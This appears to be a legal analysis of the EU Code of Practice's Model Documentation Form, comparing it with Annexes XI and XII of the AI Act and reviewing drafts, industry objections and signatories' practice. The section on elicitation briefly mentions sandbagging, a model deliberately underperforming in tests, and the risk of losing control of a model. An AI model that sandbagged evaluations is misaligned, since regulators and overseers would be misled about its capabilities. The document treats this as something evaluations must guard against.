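Oliver and Bommasani introduced the form to "streamline" the work of signatories. In their opening statement to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs similarly describe it as an easy way to document the necessary information in one place. The drafters had already tried to avoid duplication in the second draft, but admitted there that they might have "double counted in places or missed something".

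Avoiding duplication is a good reason to remove the block for models with systemic risk. A provider with a thorough Model Report would have written little or nothing in three of the block's four entries. But avoiding duplication doesn't explain why the drafters deleted the row for all models, since providers of less capable models don't write Model Reports. For those providers, the row was the Code's only requirement to document test results.

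In their introductions to the third draft and the final chapter, Oliver and Bommasani give no reason for deleting the row. They most likely decided to follow the annexes more closely. The final chapter describes the documentation duties it covers as "those concerning Annex XI, Section 1, and Annex XII", and a row based on the article alone would not fit that description.

Trade secrets are a less convincing explanation, because the row was only for authorities, which must keep such information confidential. The burden on providers may have mattered, especially if they took "all tests" literally, but the drafters could have reduced it by limiting the row to the main results for the released model.

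### Measure 10.1 and Section 2 of Annex XI

Section 2 of Annex XI, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of models with systemic risk to describe their evaluation strategies in detail, including the results, criteria, metrics and methodology for identifying limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe their adversarial testing and model adaptations, and the architecture of the system around the model.

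Signatories cover these points through Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter. In the full text of the Code from the European Commission, the measure commits them to keeping detailed descriptions of four things for the AI Office:

- the model's architecture
- how AI systems integrate the model, as far as the signatory knows
- the evaluations it conducted under the chapter, including their strategies and results
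- the safety mitigations it implemented

Signatories must keep this documentation up to date and retain it for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, but they need not compile this information in one place until the AI Office asks for it.

Measure 10.1 covers only evaluations under the Safety and Security chapter, which are about systemic risks, whereas Section 2 has no such limit. If a developer tests how well its most advanced model translates contracts, purely for commercial reasons, Section 2 appears to cover the results, but Measure 10.1 and the form do not. Even for the most capable models, a signatory could therefore follow the Code without documenting how well they perform ordinary tasks.

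Adversarial testing is less of a problem because the Safety and Security chapter includes red teaming among its evaluation methods. Model adaptations have no entry of their own. A provider would describe fine-tuning that makes a model refuse dangerous requests as a safety mitigation, and could describe other fine-tuning in the form's training process block. Providers that signed only the Safety and Security chapter, such as xAI, have not committed to completing that block or recording the same information elsewhere.

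### Evaluation in the Model Report

The Model Report requires much more detail than Measure 10.1. The evaluations behind it must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. The chapter's example methods include question sets, simulations and *human uplift studies*, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help.

These evaluations always cover four risks:

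- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Providers also have to consider other systemic risks that they identify.

Under Measure 7.3, the report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding these risks. For each evaluation, the provider describes the tests and tasks, how it conducted and scored them, and how it drew out the model's abilities. It also compares the scores across model versions and test settings and, where applicable, with human performance.

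| | Measure 10.1 documentation | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Results | From evaluations under the Safety and Security chapter | All results relevant to systemic risks |
| Methods | Evaluation strategies | Tests, tasks, procedure, scoring and comparisons |
| Elicitation | No separate requirement | Description of how the provider elicited the model's abilities |
| Samples | None required | At least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
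| Delivery to the AI Office | On request | By the time the model goes on the market, with limited exceptions |
| Updates | Provider keeps it up to date | After certain changes, and generally every six months for a provider's most capable models |

Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail in the Model Report if their size and capacity make this necessary. All signatories must generally also have independent outside experts evaluate the model, and include any available reports from them. They can do without outside experts if a similarly safe or less safe model has already been through the process. They can also do so if they searched early but found nobody qualified, but they must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

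### Elicitation and samples

A test can make a model look less capable than it is. Signatories must use state-of-the-art *elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's full ability, for example by improving the instructions, providing software tools, allowing more computation for each answer or fine-tuning the model. Their elicitation must at least match what malicious users could achieve, and it must fit the conditions in which signatories expect people to use the model. They must also minimise the risk of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test.

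Suppose a model succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts to break into a test computer. If evaluators give it only one attempt, it will probably fail. If they give it 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

Both percentages are correct for the same model and task, but 88 percent better measures the danger from an attacker who can try 20 times. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the elicitation.

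The samples let the AI Office check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, since a software bug or a model's refusal to answer can also lower it. If a bug spoiled half of the test runs, five random samples would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one spoiled run. If it spoiled a tenth, the chance would be 41 percent, and the AI Office would need 29 samples to raise it to 95 percent. Signatories must provide enough additional random samples if the AI Office asks for them.

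### Who receives the results

The AI Office receives the Model Report without having to request it. The report must be unredacted unless national security laws require redactions. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide an interim report without delay.

The interim report must include a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, but it need not include the full evaluation results. The AI Office may therefore have the provider's conclusion and reasoning, but not all the evidence, for up to three weeks after a model's launch.

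National authorities do not receive either document directly. This fits poorly with Article 53(1)(a), which entitles them to a model's technical documentation on request. The second draft would have made the documentation available to them as well as to the AI Office. Instead, a national authority would have to ask the AI Office for the results, as it does for information from the form.

Downstream providers receive neither document unless the model's provider shares them voluntarily. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would make safety measures less effective if published.

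The second draft went further, committing signatories to publish their Model Reports or similar documents, such as model cards, with redactions where necessary. The drafters had already relaxed this commitment because providers complained that it was overly burdensome and went beyond the AI Act.

### Other models and the dispute over Article 53(1)(a)

The hypothetical model with 72 billion parameters is below the threshold for systemic risk. Unless the Commission designates it as having systemic risk on other grounds, its provider does not have to write a Model Report or follow Measure 10.1. The provider can complete every field on the form without recording any test results. Whether this satisfies the AI Act depends on how Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI are read together.

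The structure of the annex suggests that it does. Section 1 lists what all providers must document and does not mention evaluation results. Section 2 includes them in the "additional information" about models with systemic risk, which suggests that providers of other models do not have to document them. On this reading, the article's reference to evaluation results summarises the annex as a whole, and each provider follows only the sections that apply to its model.

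Leaving evaluations out of the form would also be proportionate. Section 1 adjusts the documentation to a model's size and risk profile, and legislators may have wanted to spare developers of less capable models from reporting evaluations.

The Commission's approval of the Code gives this reading some support. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* reports that the Commission found the Code adequate and concluded that it contributes to the proper application of the Act. One might expect the Commission to have noticed if the Code had failed to cover part of a central duty. But the Commission assessed the Code as a whole, which is still being monitored and may be adapted, and its assessment does not settle what the article means.

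The article requires every provider without an exemption to document the model's testing process and "the results of its evaluation", whether or not the model has systemic risk. Annex XI sets only the minimum content, so an item that Section 1 doesn't list may still be required.

If Section 1 were exhaustive for most models, the article's reference to evaluation results would have no effect for them, and its reference to the testing process would lose most of its meaning. Section 1 covers the training process in some detail, but for testing it covers only the data.

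Section 2 still has a purpose if all providers must document their results, because it requires a detailed description of evaluation strategies, including criteria, metrics and the methodology for identifying limitations. The provider of an ordinary model could briefly list its tests and scores, while the provider of a model with systemic risk would have to explain them in depth. This interpretation is more convincing because it gives effect to both the article and the annex, with only a small overlap where Section 2 mentions results. The form therefore probably omits something that Article 53(1)(a) requires.

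The drafting history adds only a little to this argument. In the first two drafts, the drafters treated test results as a requirement of the article, and they had legal advice from the AI Office. But they did not write the Act, and they may have changed the form because they concluded their earlier interpretation was wrong.

Even on this stricter reading, Article 53 requires providers to document their results but does not prescribe particular tests. Article 55 expressly requires model evaluations, but only for models with systemic risk. If the provider of any other model did no evaluation, it might have no results to document, although it should still be able to describe its testing process, if only by stating that there was none.

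Measure 1.1 sets only a minimum, so a signatory can address the uncertainty with little effort by attaching a page to the form that lists the main tests, the model version tested, the settings and the scores. It would then have an answer ready if the AI Office asked for additional information. A signatory that leaves the results out may never be challenged, but it could not be certain that it complied with the Act.

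Providers outside the Code have a stronger reason to add the results, because they would have to defend the omission themselves.

### What a downstream provider can do

Under Article 53(1)(b), downstream providers should get a good understanding of what a model can and cannot do. The form helps by listing the model's intended uses, its types of input and output, and information about its training data. These details show what the provider designed the model to do, but give little indication of how well the model does it.

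The first two drafts would not have solved this problem, because their entries on testing were only for authorities, so downstream providers lost no entitlement when the drafters removed them. But downstream providers probably have the most practical use for scores, because they must choose between models and decide what they can safely build.

Suppose a company is comparing two models for summarising Finnish doctors' letters. Both accept text, have between 50 and 100 billion parameters, and were trained mainly on web pages. Both providers list summarisation as an intended use. One model omits an important fact, such as an allergy, from 2 percent of its summaries, and the other from 10 percent. The company could receive almost identical entries for the two models and be unable to tell from them which is safer.

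The company could first look for published model cards. The second draft of the Code noted that providers typically publish model or system cards alongside models with systemic risk. These can contain useful scores, but they have no common format. The company would also have to check that the scores are comparable. If one provider gave its model a single attempt at each question and another counted the best of several, a higher score might only reflect the extra attempts. Summaries of Model Reports are less likely to help, since an evaluation of whether a model could assist a cyberattack has little bearing on how well it summarises a doctor's letter.

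If the model's provider has signed the Transparency chapter, the company can request any existing test results on Finnish medical text under the 14-day rule. The company could easily show that it needs them to understand the model's limitations. It may also need them to comply with the Act, depending on what the Act requires of its own product. The provider can withhold trade secrets, although it would be hard to argue that a score on a standard public test is one.

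The requirements for the Model Report are a useful guide to what the company should ask, even though they give it no right to the answers:

- Which tests did the provider run in Finnish or on medical text?
- Which version of the model did it test, and is this the version on sale?
- How did it score the answers?
- How many attempts did the model have, and which tools could it use?
- How did the results compare with human performance?
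- Can the provider share a few randomly chosen inputs and outputs?

The Transparency chapter commits signatories to providing information, but it probably does not oblige them to run new tests. If a company asks how a model performs in Finnish, the provider might reply that it has never tested the model in that language. That reply would still be useful, because the company would know that it could not rely on the provider's testing for Finnish.

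The company will need to test the models itself in any case, since its own instructions and software affect the results. In a test on 100 letters, a model with a 2 percent error rate would almost always make fewer errors than one with a 10 percent rate. Smaller differences take much more work to detect. If the rates were 2 and 4 percent, the better model would make fewer errors on 100 letters only about three times in four. With 1,000 letters it would almost always do so, but someone with medical knowledge would have to check 2,000 summaries. Every company with the same question would have to repeat this work unless the model providers published reliable results.

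## How the form compares with Annexes XI and XII

Most of the form restates the two annexes, often in the same words. But some of its entries have no counterpart in either annex, and some facts that the annexes list are missing from the form or reach their recipients in vaguer terms.

### The annexes and the form side by side

The table compares the form with Section 1 of Annex XI, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and with Annex XII. It leaves out Section 2 of Annex XI, which covers evaluation results. In the last column, "repeated" means the form covers an item in much the same terms, and "more specific" means it adds units, categories or a minimum precision. "Weaker" means a recipient can receive less information than the annex lists.

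| Item | Annex XI | Annex XII | On the form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable AI systems | 1(a) | 1(a) | Intended or prohibited uses; suitable or unsuitable systems | Weaker |
| Acceptable use policy | 1(b) | 1(b) | Link, copy, or statement that none exists | Repeated |
| Date of release, methods of distribution | 1(c) | 1(c) | Two dates; channels, with level of access for authorities | More specific |
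| Interaction with outside hardware and software | – | 1(d) | Hardware and software required to use the model | Weaker |
| Versions of relevant software | – | 1(e) | Required software, with versions | Repeated |
| Architecture | 1(d), 2 | 1(f) | General description in about 20 words | Repeated from Annex XII; weaker than Annex XI |
| Number of parameters | 1(d) | 1(f) | Exact figure for the AI Office, range for the others | More specific for the AI Office; weaker for the others |
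| Types of input and output | 1(e) | 1(g), 2(b) | Tick-boxes | Repeated |
| Format of inputs and outputs | 1(e) | 1(g), 2(b) | No entry | Weaker |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | – | 2(b) | A size for each type | Repeated |
| Licence | 1(f) | 1(h) | Link for authorities, type for downstream providers | Repeated for authorities; weaker for downstream providers |
| Technical means for integration | 2(a) | 2(a) | Description for downstream providers only | Repeated for downstream providers; weaker for authorities |
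| Design of the model and its training | 2(b) | – | Three written entries | Repeated |
| Type, provenance and curation of data | 2(c) | 2(c) | Tick-boxes and a written entry | More specific |
| Amount, scope and selection of data; measures on unsuitable data and bias | 2(c) | – | Five entries | More specific |
| Training time and computation | 2(d) | – | Figures for the AI Office, coarser versions for national authorities | More specific for the AI Office; weaker for national authorities |
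| Energy consumption | 2(e) | – | Energy for training, computation for inference | More specific for training; weaker for inference |

The drafters copied some of the annexes' wording closely, including its problems. For example, the term "parameters" in the entry on the training process comes from point 2(b) of Annex XI, and neither text defines it.

The form's more specific entries mostly clarify how to report information that the annex already lists. Point 2(c) lists "the number of data points" without a unit, so a provider could count tokens, documents or gigabytes. On the form, the provider states the unit and gives separate figures for training, testing and validation. Point 2(d) lists "training time", which a provider could give as a rough number of weeks. On the form, the provider gives the AI Office wall-clock days and hardware days for each type of chip. These instructions create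 some work for providers but introduce no new subject.

### Entries that the annexes do not list

Neither annex lists the names of the provider and the model, though a document that didn't name its subject would be useless. Other additions are more debatable:

| Entry | Closest phrase in the annexes | Does the phrase cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of authenticity | "A general description" of the model | Barely |
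| Model dependencies | "The process for its development" | Yes |
| EU market date | "The date of release" | Yes |
| Level of access | "Methods of distribution" | Yes |
| Additional assets | "Technical means" for integration, such as tools | Some of them |
| Rights to third-party data | "How the data was obtained and selected" | Probably |
| Method of measuring computation in training | "Other relevant details related to the training" | Yes |
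| Methods of measuring energy and inference computation | "Known or estimated energy consumption" | Probably |

The form's request for evidence of authenticity has the weakest basis in the annexes. A secure hash only lets a recipient confirm which file the document is about, and doesn't describe the model itself.

Asking about model dependencies is much easier to defend, because a company that fine-tuned another model can hardly describe its development process without naming the original. The level of access is also a natural part of describing distribution, since offering a model for download is a different method from offering it through an API.

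The annexes do not specify whether "the date of release" means the first release anywhere or the first release in the EU. Legislators arguably meant the EU date, because the Act's duties for providers begin when a model enters the EU market. If so, the worldwide date is the form's addition.

Of the items listed under additional assets, inference code is a tool that a company may need to build the model into a product, but training data and evaluation code usually are not. In any case, the entry does not require providers to reveal anything new.

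A company that licensed a newspaper archive obtained the data through the licence, so its description of how it did so should mention the licence. One could object that "obtained" refers only to the practical means of getting the data, and that rights belong under the separate copyright duty in Article 53(1)(c). The drafters reduced the overlap by letting providers skip the description of how they obtained the data if the public training summary already contains it.

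A provider might similarly argue that it has no duty to explain its measurement methods until the Commission prescribes methods under Article 53(5). But point 2(e) permits estimates of energy consumption, and an authority can do little with an estimate if it doesn't know how the provider made it.

### Where the form falls short

The form includes the exact parameter count, but only the AI Office receives it. Downstream providers get a range, such as 50 to 100 billion, although Annex XII says they should get the "number of parameters", which ordinarily means a single figure. The best legal defence for giving only a range is Article 53(1)(b), which requires providers to inform downstream providers "without prejudice to" the protection of trade secrets. A company that has already published its parameter count cannot use this defence.

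The range is harder to justify for national authorities, because Article 53(1)(a), which covers the documentation for authorities, contains no exception for trade secrets. The same objection applies to the coarser figures authorities get for training time and computation. A defender of the form could reply that the documentation contains the exact figures, as Annex XI requires, and that the AI Office can pass them on when an authority needs them.

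Annex XI also lists the technical means of integration, which the form marks only for downstream providers. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have given this information to the authorities too. The omission matters little, because the AI Office can request anything it needs. Annex XII lists "the licence for the model", but the form entitles downstream providers only to a description of the type of licence.

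The form has no place for some of the information listed in the annexes, such as the format of inputs and outputs. For example, a provider can tick "Audio" without recording whether the model accepts MP3 files or only uncompressed sound.

A more serious gap concerns point 1(d) of Annex XII, which covers how the model interacts with outside hardware and software. Many current models can run code, search the web or operate other programs, and a company building an AI agent needs to know how this works. The form covers only the hardware and software *required* to use the model. A provider that offers its model through an API could write "N/A" for both and leave out all the tools that the model can operate. The second draft had a separate item for this interaction. Providers can still describe it under "Technical means for model integration", but nothing in that entry prompts them to.

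Both annexes require providers to document the tasks that a model "is intended to perform". Providers can answer the form's entry on intended uses in other ways, so a completed form may not mention any of these tasks.

Annex XI also requires a "detailed description" of the model's elements, including its architecture. The form calls for a "general description" in about 20 words, which leaves little room for detail. Signatories supply the missing detail under Measure 10.1 if their model has systemic risk, but there is no such supplement for a large model just below the threshold.

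On the form, providers report the number of operations used for inference instead of the energy consumed. Annex XI mentions computational resources only as a basis for the energy figure "where the energy consumption of the model is unknown". A provider that runs its model in its own data centres may have measured the electricity used. It should arguably report that figure under the annex, but on the form it reports only the operations.

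To be safe, a signatory can fill these gaps by adding a page on file formats, external tools, intended tasks and any inference energy it has measured.

### What the drafters cut after the second draft

The second draft covered much more than the published form. The table lists the main items the published form omits, except those on evaluation, alongside the nearest wording in Annex XI.

| Item in the second draft | Closest phrase in Annex XI | Cut in |
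|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters active during inference | "Number of parameters" | Third draft |
| Types of high-risk AI system suited to the model | "Type and nature of AI systems" | Third draft |
| Ten elements that an acceptable use policy must contain | None | Third draft |
| Period in which the provider collected data, for each method | "How the data was obtained" | Third draft |
| Names and operators of web crawlers, and their treatment of website owners' preferences | "How the data was obtained" | Third draft |
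| Names of annotation firms, with the number and location of workers | "How the data was obtained" | Third draft |
| Share of data from each source | "Provenance" and "number of data points" | Third draft |
| Products and services from which user data came | "Provenance" | Final version |
| Number of chips used in training | "Computational resources used to train the model" | Third draft |
| Owner and location of the hardware | "Other relevant details related to the training" | Third draft |
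| Energy mix and emissions | None | Third draft |

Several of these dropped items had at least as good a basis in the annex as entries that stayed in the form. The number of active parameters falls under the requirement to state the number of parameters, and the share of data from each source fairly directly describes the data's provenance. The list of required elements for an acceptable use policy went beyond the annexes, which only require providers to document whatever policy applies. Under the second draft, that policy would have had to contain specific elements, including rules for warning and suspending users.

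The annex also omits emissions, as it covers energy but not its environmental effects. An authority cannot work out emissions from the energy figure without the location or energy mix. If the hypothetical model's 3,200 MWh came from a grid that emits 50 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, training caused 160 tonnes of emissions, compared with about 1,900 tonnes at 600 grams.

The AI Office can still estimate the number of chips by dividing hardware days by wall-clock days. For the hypothetical model, the rounded entries of 2 × 10^5 H100-days and 5 × 10^1 days give 4,000 chips, close to the 4,096 assumed. The estimate is an average over the period, so it would not show a change in the number of chips partway through.

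Of the items left out of the form, the data collection periods may matter most to downstream providers in practice, because they would have shown how recent a model's knowledge was. A company building a tax adviser, for example, needs to know whether the training data predates the latest tax reform. Since the form does not date the data, the company would have to check the provider's other publications or ask the provider.

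The law firm Paul, Weiss (2025) describes the changes to the Transparency chapter after the third draft as minor and made "in all cases to soften obligations". This is mostly but not entirely right. Oliver and Bommasani had limited the entries on the data's type, provenance, scope and curation to training data in the third draft, but they extended them to testing and validation data in the final version, which brought the form closer to Annex XI. They also added the 14-day deadline for answering downstream providers.

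### Objections to the form and to the rest of the Code

Companies and trade associations often complained that the Code went beyond the AI Act, but much of this criticism was about other chapters. Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* criticised copyright rules and mandatory outside risk assessments under the heading "Scope Creep", and the parameter counts and energy figures under "Excessive Demands".

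Microsoft was more specific about the form. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it welcomed the transparency section's "stronger alignment" with the Act, and most of its recommendations were about the safety rules, such as dropping reports on near-misses. But it also singled out five parts of the form:

| Microsoft's objection | Wording in Annex XI | Final form |
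|---|---|---|
| Providers of models with systemic risk would explain departures from standard architectures | "Detailed description" of the model's elements | Removed |
| Providers would give the amount of data to two significant figures rather than as a range | "The number of data points" | Kept for the AI Office; at least one significant figure for national authorities |
| Providers would describe methods and models for generating synthetic data | "How the data was obtained and selected" | Kept |
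| Providers would report computation used for inference | "Energy consumption of the model" | Kept |
| Providers would describe how they addressed harmful and personal data | Measures "to detect the unsuitability of data sources" | Reworded |

Microsoft's case was strongest on harmful and personal data. The third draft covered methods to "address" such data, whereas the annex covers only methods to detect unsuitable sources. In the final version, the drafters changed the verb to "detect" and mentioned personal data only in cases that lead to unlawful processing. They only partly made the same change for bias, where the annex also refers only to detection.

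The Act's wording does not support Microsoft's objection to reporting exact amounts of data, because Annex XI lists the number of data points and a range would provide less than that. Microsoft also cited trade secrets, which is a separate argument. Its objection to reporting synthetic data is weak too, because Annex XI covers how data was obtained, and that includes generating it with another model.

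On inference, Microsoft argued that the Act "only concerns compute used in model development". This is true of point 2(d), under which the second draft had placed the inference entry. The drafters moved the entry to the energy block in the third draft. In the final version, they added a footnote citing point 2(e), which is not limited to training.

In their joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, model providers called for transparency measures limited to what Annexes XI and XII list. But the annexes do list the release dates, distribution methods and parameter counts they complained about. Their objection to the level of detail was stronger, since the second draft required a separate release date for every distribution channel. They were also right that the Act does not mention hardware ownership or emissions. They added that disclosing the location of data centres could help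 attackers.

The German internet industry association eco was more favourable. Its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) welcomed the form as a useful guide for smaller companies and approved of the short recommended lengths. But some of its criticism was mistaken. It objected that providers would struggle to measure the energy used in inference, but they only had to report the number of operations. It also considered the information on websites too detailed, although the third draft's form had only a tick-box for web crawling. eco may have been thinking of the public training summary.

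The broadest complaints about the Code contain little about the form. In *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), 15 digital associations criticised "heavy and complicated requirements and reporting obligations" without naming any entry in the form. When Meta refused to sign the final Code, its executive Joel Kaplan wrote of measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in PC Gamer's *A week after Meta turned it down, Google agrees to sign*. The quoted statement does not mention documentation. Google signed but warned about departures from copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets. Only the concern about trade secrets could plausibly apply to the form.

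Other groups were more satisfied with the final text, or thought the drafters had already conceded too much. Hadrien Valembois of the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, saw "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act", according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) argued that the third draft was moving away from the spirit of the Act. One of its complaints was about public access rather than the number of entries, since providers had to publish only their contact details.

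### Does the form exceed the Act?

The annexes list what the documentation must contain "at least", so the Act can require an entry that they don't mention. Many of their points also begin with a broad category followed by "including", and Annex XI covers "other relevant details related to the training". Article 53 also requires the documentation for downstream providers to give them a good understanding of the model. Knowing that a model is a fine-tuned version of another helps them understand it, whether or not Annex XII mentions fine-tuning.

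The opposite argument relies on the Code's limited purpose. According to the European Commission, the Code helps providers meet their obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". A minimum in the Act does not by itself permit a higher one in a voluntary code. If the words "at least" were enough, the drafters could have added anything, including a provider's profits or the names of its engineers. Each addition therefore needs some basis in Article 53 or in the general wording of the annexes.

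Most of the published form passes this stricter test. The doubtful cases are the evidence of authenticity and some of the additional assets, and providers only have to record these "where available" or "if any". The objection that the documentation rules went beyond the Act was much stronger for the second draft, which included emissions figures and rules for acceptable use policies.

Annex XI refers to "the size and risk profile of the model", which suggests that the provider of a small, low-risk model can give less detail, even on listed items. The form has no shorter version for such models. The entries and recommended lengths are the same for a model with two billion parameters as for one with two trillion. For a small, low-risk model, the form may therefore exceed the annex even on items that appear in both. The provider can write brief answers, since the lengths are only recommendations,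 but it still has to give the figures for data, computation and energy.

Annex XII has no such qualification, so a model provider can justify giving downstream providers less information only by citing trade secrets or the words "where applicable", which accompany some of the annex's items.

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory cannot skip an entry on the grounds that it is excessive. Paul, Weiss therefore lists commitments that may go beyond the Act among the risks companies weigh before signing. A provider outside the Code could leave out a hash on the grounds that the annex does not ask for one, but it would find it harder to defend leaving out the name of the model it had fine-tuned.

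### If the Commission amends the annexes

The Commission could settle some of these disputes by amending the annexes through a delegated act under Article 53(6), although the European Parliament or the Council could block the act. The Commission does not appear to have used this power so far.

According to eco, the Act is a democratically agreed balance of interests, and any additions need a legislative procedure. But the legislators agreed that the Commission could change these lists, although they did not give that power to the experts who wrote the Code.

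An amendment to the annexes would change the duties of all non-exempt providers, whether or not they signed the Code. It would not automatically change the form, which is an appendix to the Code. The form's methodology entries allow for a delegated act, but there is no similar wording for a change to the annexes.

If the Commission added the number of active parameters to both annexes, every provider would have to document that number and make it available to downstream providers once the change applied. A signatory that completed the current form would still keep its commitment under Measure 1.1 but would no longer meet the Act's minimum. It would need to add the number on a separate page until the AI Office arranged a new version of the form.

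If the Commission instead removed an item from one of the annexes, providers outside the Code could stop recording it, unless Article 53 still required it for another reason. Signatories would remain committed to recording it for as long as it stayed on the form.

The mismatch could last for some time. The European Commission expects the AI Office to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by about July 2027. The office may also facilitate updates between reviews and propose a streamlined process for them.

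Some missing items would be easier to add than others, because the Commission's power to add them is tied to technological developments. Active parameters would probably qualify because of mixture-of-experts designs. Emissions are less certain. The Commission could argue that the growth of AI has made them more important, but opponents would reply that adding them is a change in environmental policy and belongs in a revision of the Act.

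## The form in use

No provider appears to have published a completed Model Documentation Form, and public reports on the AI Office's requests for information do not mention one. Outsiders can see which companies have committed to recording the information in the form, how some of them let customers request it, and what providers publish in the separate template for training data.

### Who has signed

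In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Europe. The other twelve are ServiceNow, WRITER, Cohere, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, Bria AI, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. The Commission adds names as it confirms signatures, so the list may have grown since.

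A company on the list does not necessarily have a completed form. It may keep the same information in its own records, its models may qualify for the open-source exemption, or they may have been on the market before August 2025 and still be in the transition period.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which divides its documentation in two. For a model with systemic risk, it has committed to a Model Report and to the records of architecture and evaluations under Measure 10.1. For training data, computation, energy and everything it owes downstream providers, it must show the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act. A company that builds on xAI's Grok models could not invoke the Code's 14-day deadline if it needed more information about their limitations.

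### How customers obtain the documentation

Signatories should give downstream providers the entries intended for them without waiting for a request, but the public pages of two large signatories mainly explain how to request them.

Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* is a page where the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers can inquire about "information contained in the Model Documentation Form". This wording suggests that Google uses the form itself, but Google may only be using the name as shorthand for the information the Code requires. Although the page also addresses national authorities, under the Code they send their requests through the AI Office.

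OpenAI's customers can request "relevant EU AI Act model documentation" through an online reporting form, according to OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page. The same form accepts copyright complaints. OpenAI promises to acknowledge and review each submission but gives no deadline on the page. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) lists model documentation among the resources the company provides to customers, alongside system cards and usage policies.

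Offering only a request form would not make the information available proactively. Google and OpenAI may also share the form's entries for downstream providers where outsiders would not see them, by sending them to customers or showing them in a private account.

Both companies publish their training summaries, as the Act requires. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family and, like the Model Documentation Form, includes an entry on model dependencies. Google states there that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification of an earlier model and that later models in the family are based on it, and refers readers to the model cards for details of individual models. This is more helpful than the "N/A" that the form would accept for Gemini 3 Pro, but a customer using another model in the family has to look up a second document.

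A company that discloses little publicly may still have filled in the form well. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, by Stanford University's research centre CRFM, gives Mistral a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires training data, and quotes the company's statement that "We do not communicate on our training datasets". As a signatory, Mistral must nevertheless record the sources of its data for any new model that is not exempt, and its customers should receive the form's ticked boxes showing those sources. If Mistral does this, its customers will know more about where its data comes from than the researchers could find out.

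### Apertus and its "Code of Practice" document

The Swiss Apertus models seemed the most likely to have a published form. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre developed them with "due consideration" to the AI Act's transparency obligations, according to EPFL's announcement *Apertus*. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509*, the model card for the first large model, has a heading for "EU AI Act Transparency Documentation and Code of Practice", and the model's repository contains a PDF called "Apertus_EU_Code_of_Practice".

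The name doesn't show that the PDF is a completed form, because the Code also has chapters on copyright and safety. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the newer Apertus 1.5, cites the PDF as a source for a summary of the developers' copyright policy, the subject of the Copyright chapter. The PDF may also contain facts that belong on the form, but this citation isn't evidence that it does.

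The developers had not committed to completing the form. They are not on the Commission's list of signatories, and in the summary they ticked "No" when asked whether they had signed the Code.

They probably did not have to prepare the Act's technical documentation either, because of the open-source exemption. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Apertus* (2025), the first Apertus models have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and their weights, code and training data are public. If Apertus 1.5 has equivalent terms, it should qualify too, unless its usage policy restricts what people may do with it.

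The exemption would not apply to a model with systemic risk, but Apertus 1.5 is probably below the threshold. Processing its 17 trillion text tokens once would take the 70-billion-parameter version about

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

Images, audio and any repeated passes over the data would have to add another 40 percent to reach 10^25.

### What the Apertus training summary contains

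The exemption does not cover the public training summary, so the developers had to publish one. The summary uses a different template, but several of its answers would also fit the Model Documentation Form.

| Entry on the form | Corresponding information in the Apertus 1.5 summary |
|---|---|
| Provider and model name | Swiss National AI Institute; four versions in two sizes |
| Model dependencies | "N/A" |
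| EU market date | 14 July 2026 |
| Acceptable use policy | Link |
| Amount of training data | 17 trillion text tokens; 1 million to 1 billion images; 10,000 to 1 million hours of audio |
| Sources of data | "Yes" for public datasets, crawling and synthetic data; "No" for private, user and other data |
| Scope of data | More than 1,000 languages, with an emphasis on law, medicine and science |
| Selection and curation | Named datasets, permissive licences only, removal of duplicates and low-quality material |
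| Measures against unsuitable data | Filters for toxic text and personal information |
| Measures against bias | None described |
| Architecture, computation and energy | No fields for these |

The text figure would be precise enough to meet the form's requirement of two significant figures for the AI Office, but the upper limit for images is a thousand times the lower one.

The developers name their main datasets, so outsiders can question even that wide range. One image dataset is "billion-scale", and two others contain 100 million and 85 million examples. Together, these would exceed the developers' stated maximum of one billion images. The range can be correct only if the developers left out some of this material, which is plausible because they filtered several datasets before training. The form does not require providers to name their datasets, so even an official with the completed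 form might be unable to make this check.

The developers also give 28 April 2026 as the cutoff for their pre-training data, a date that the form would not record.

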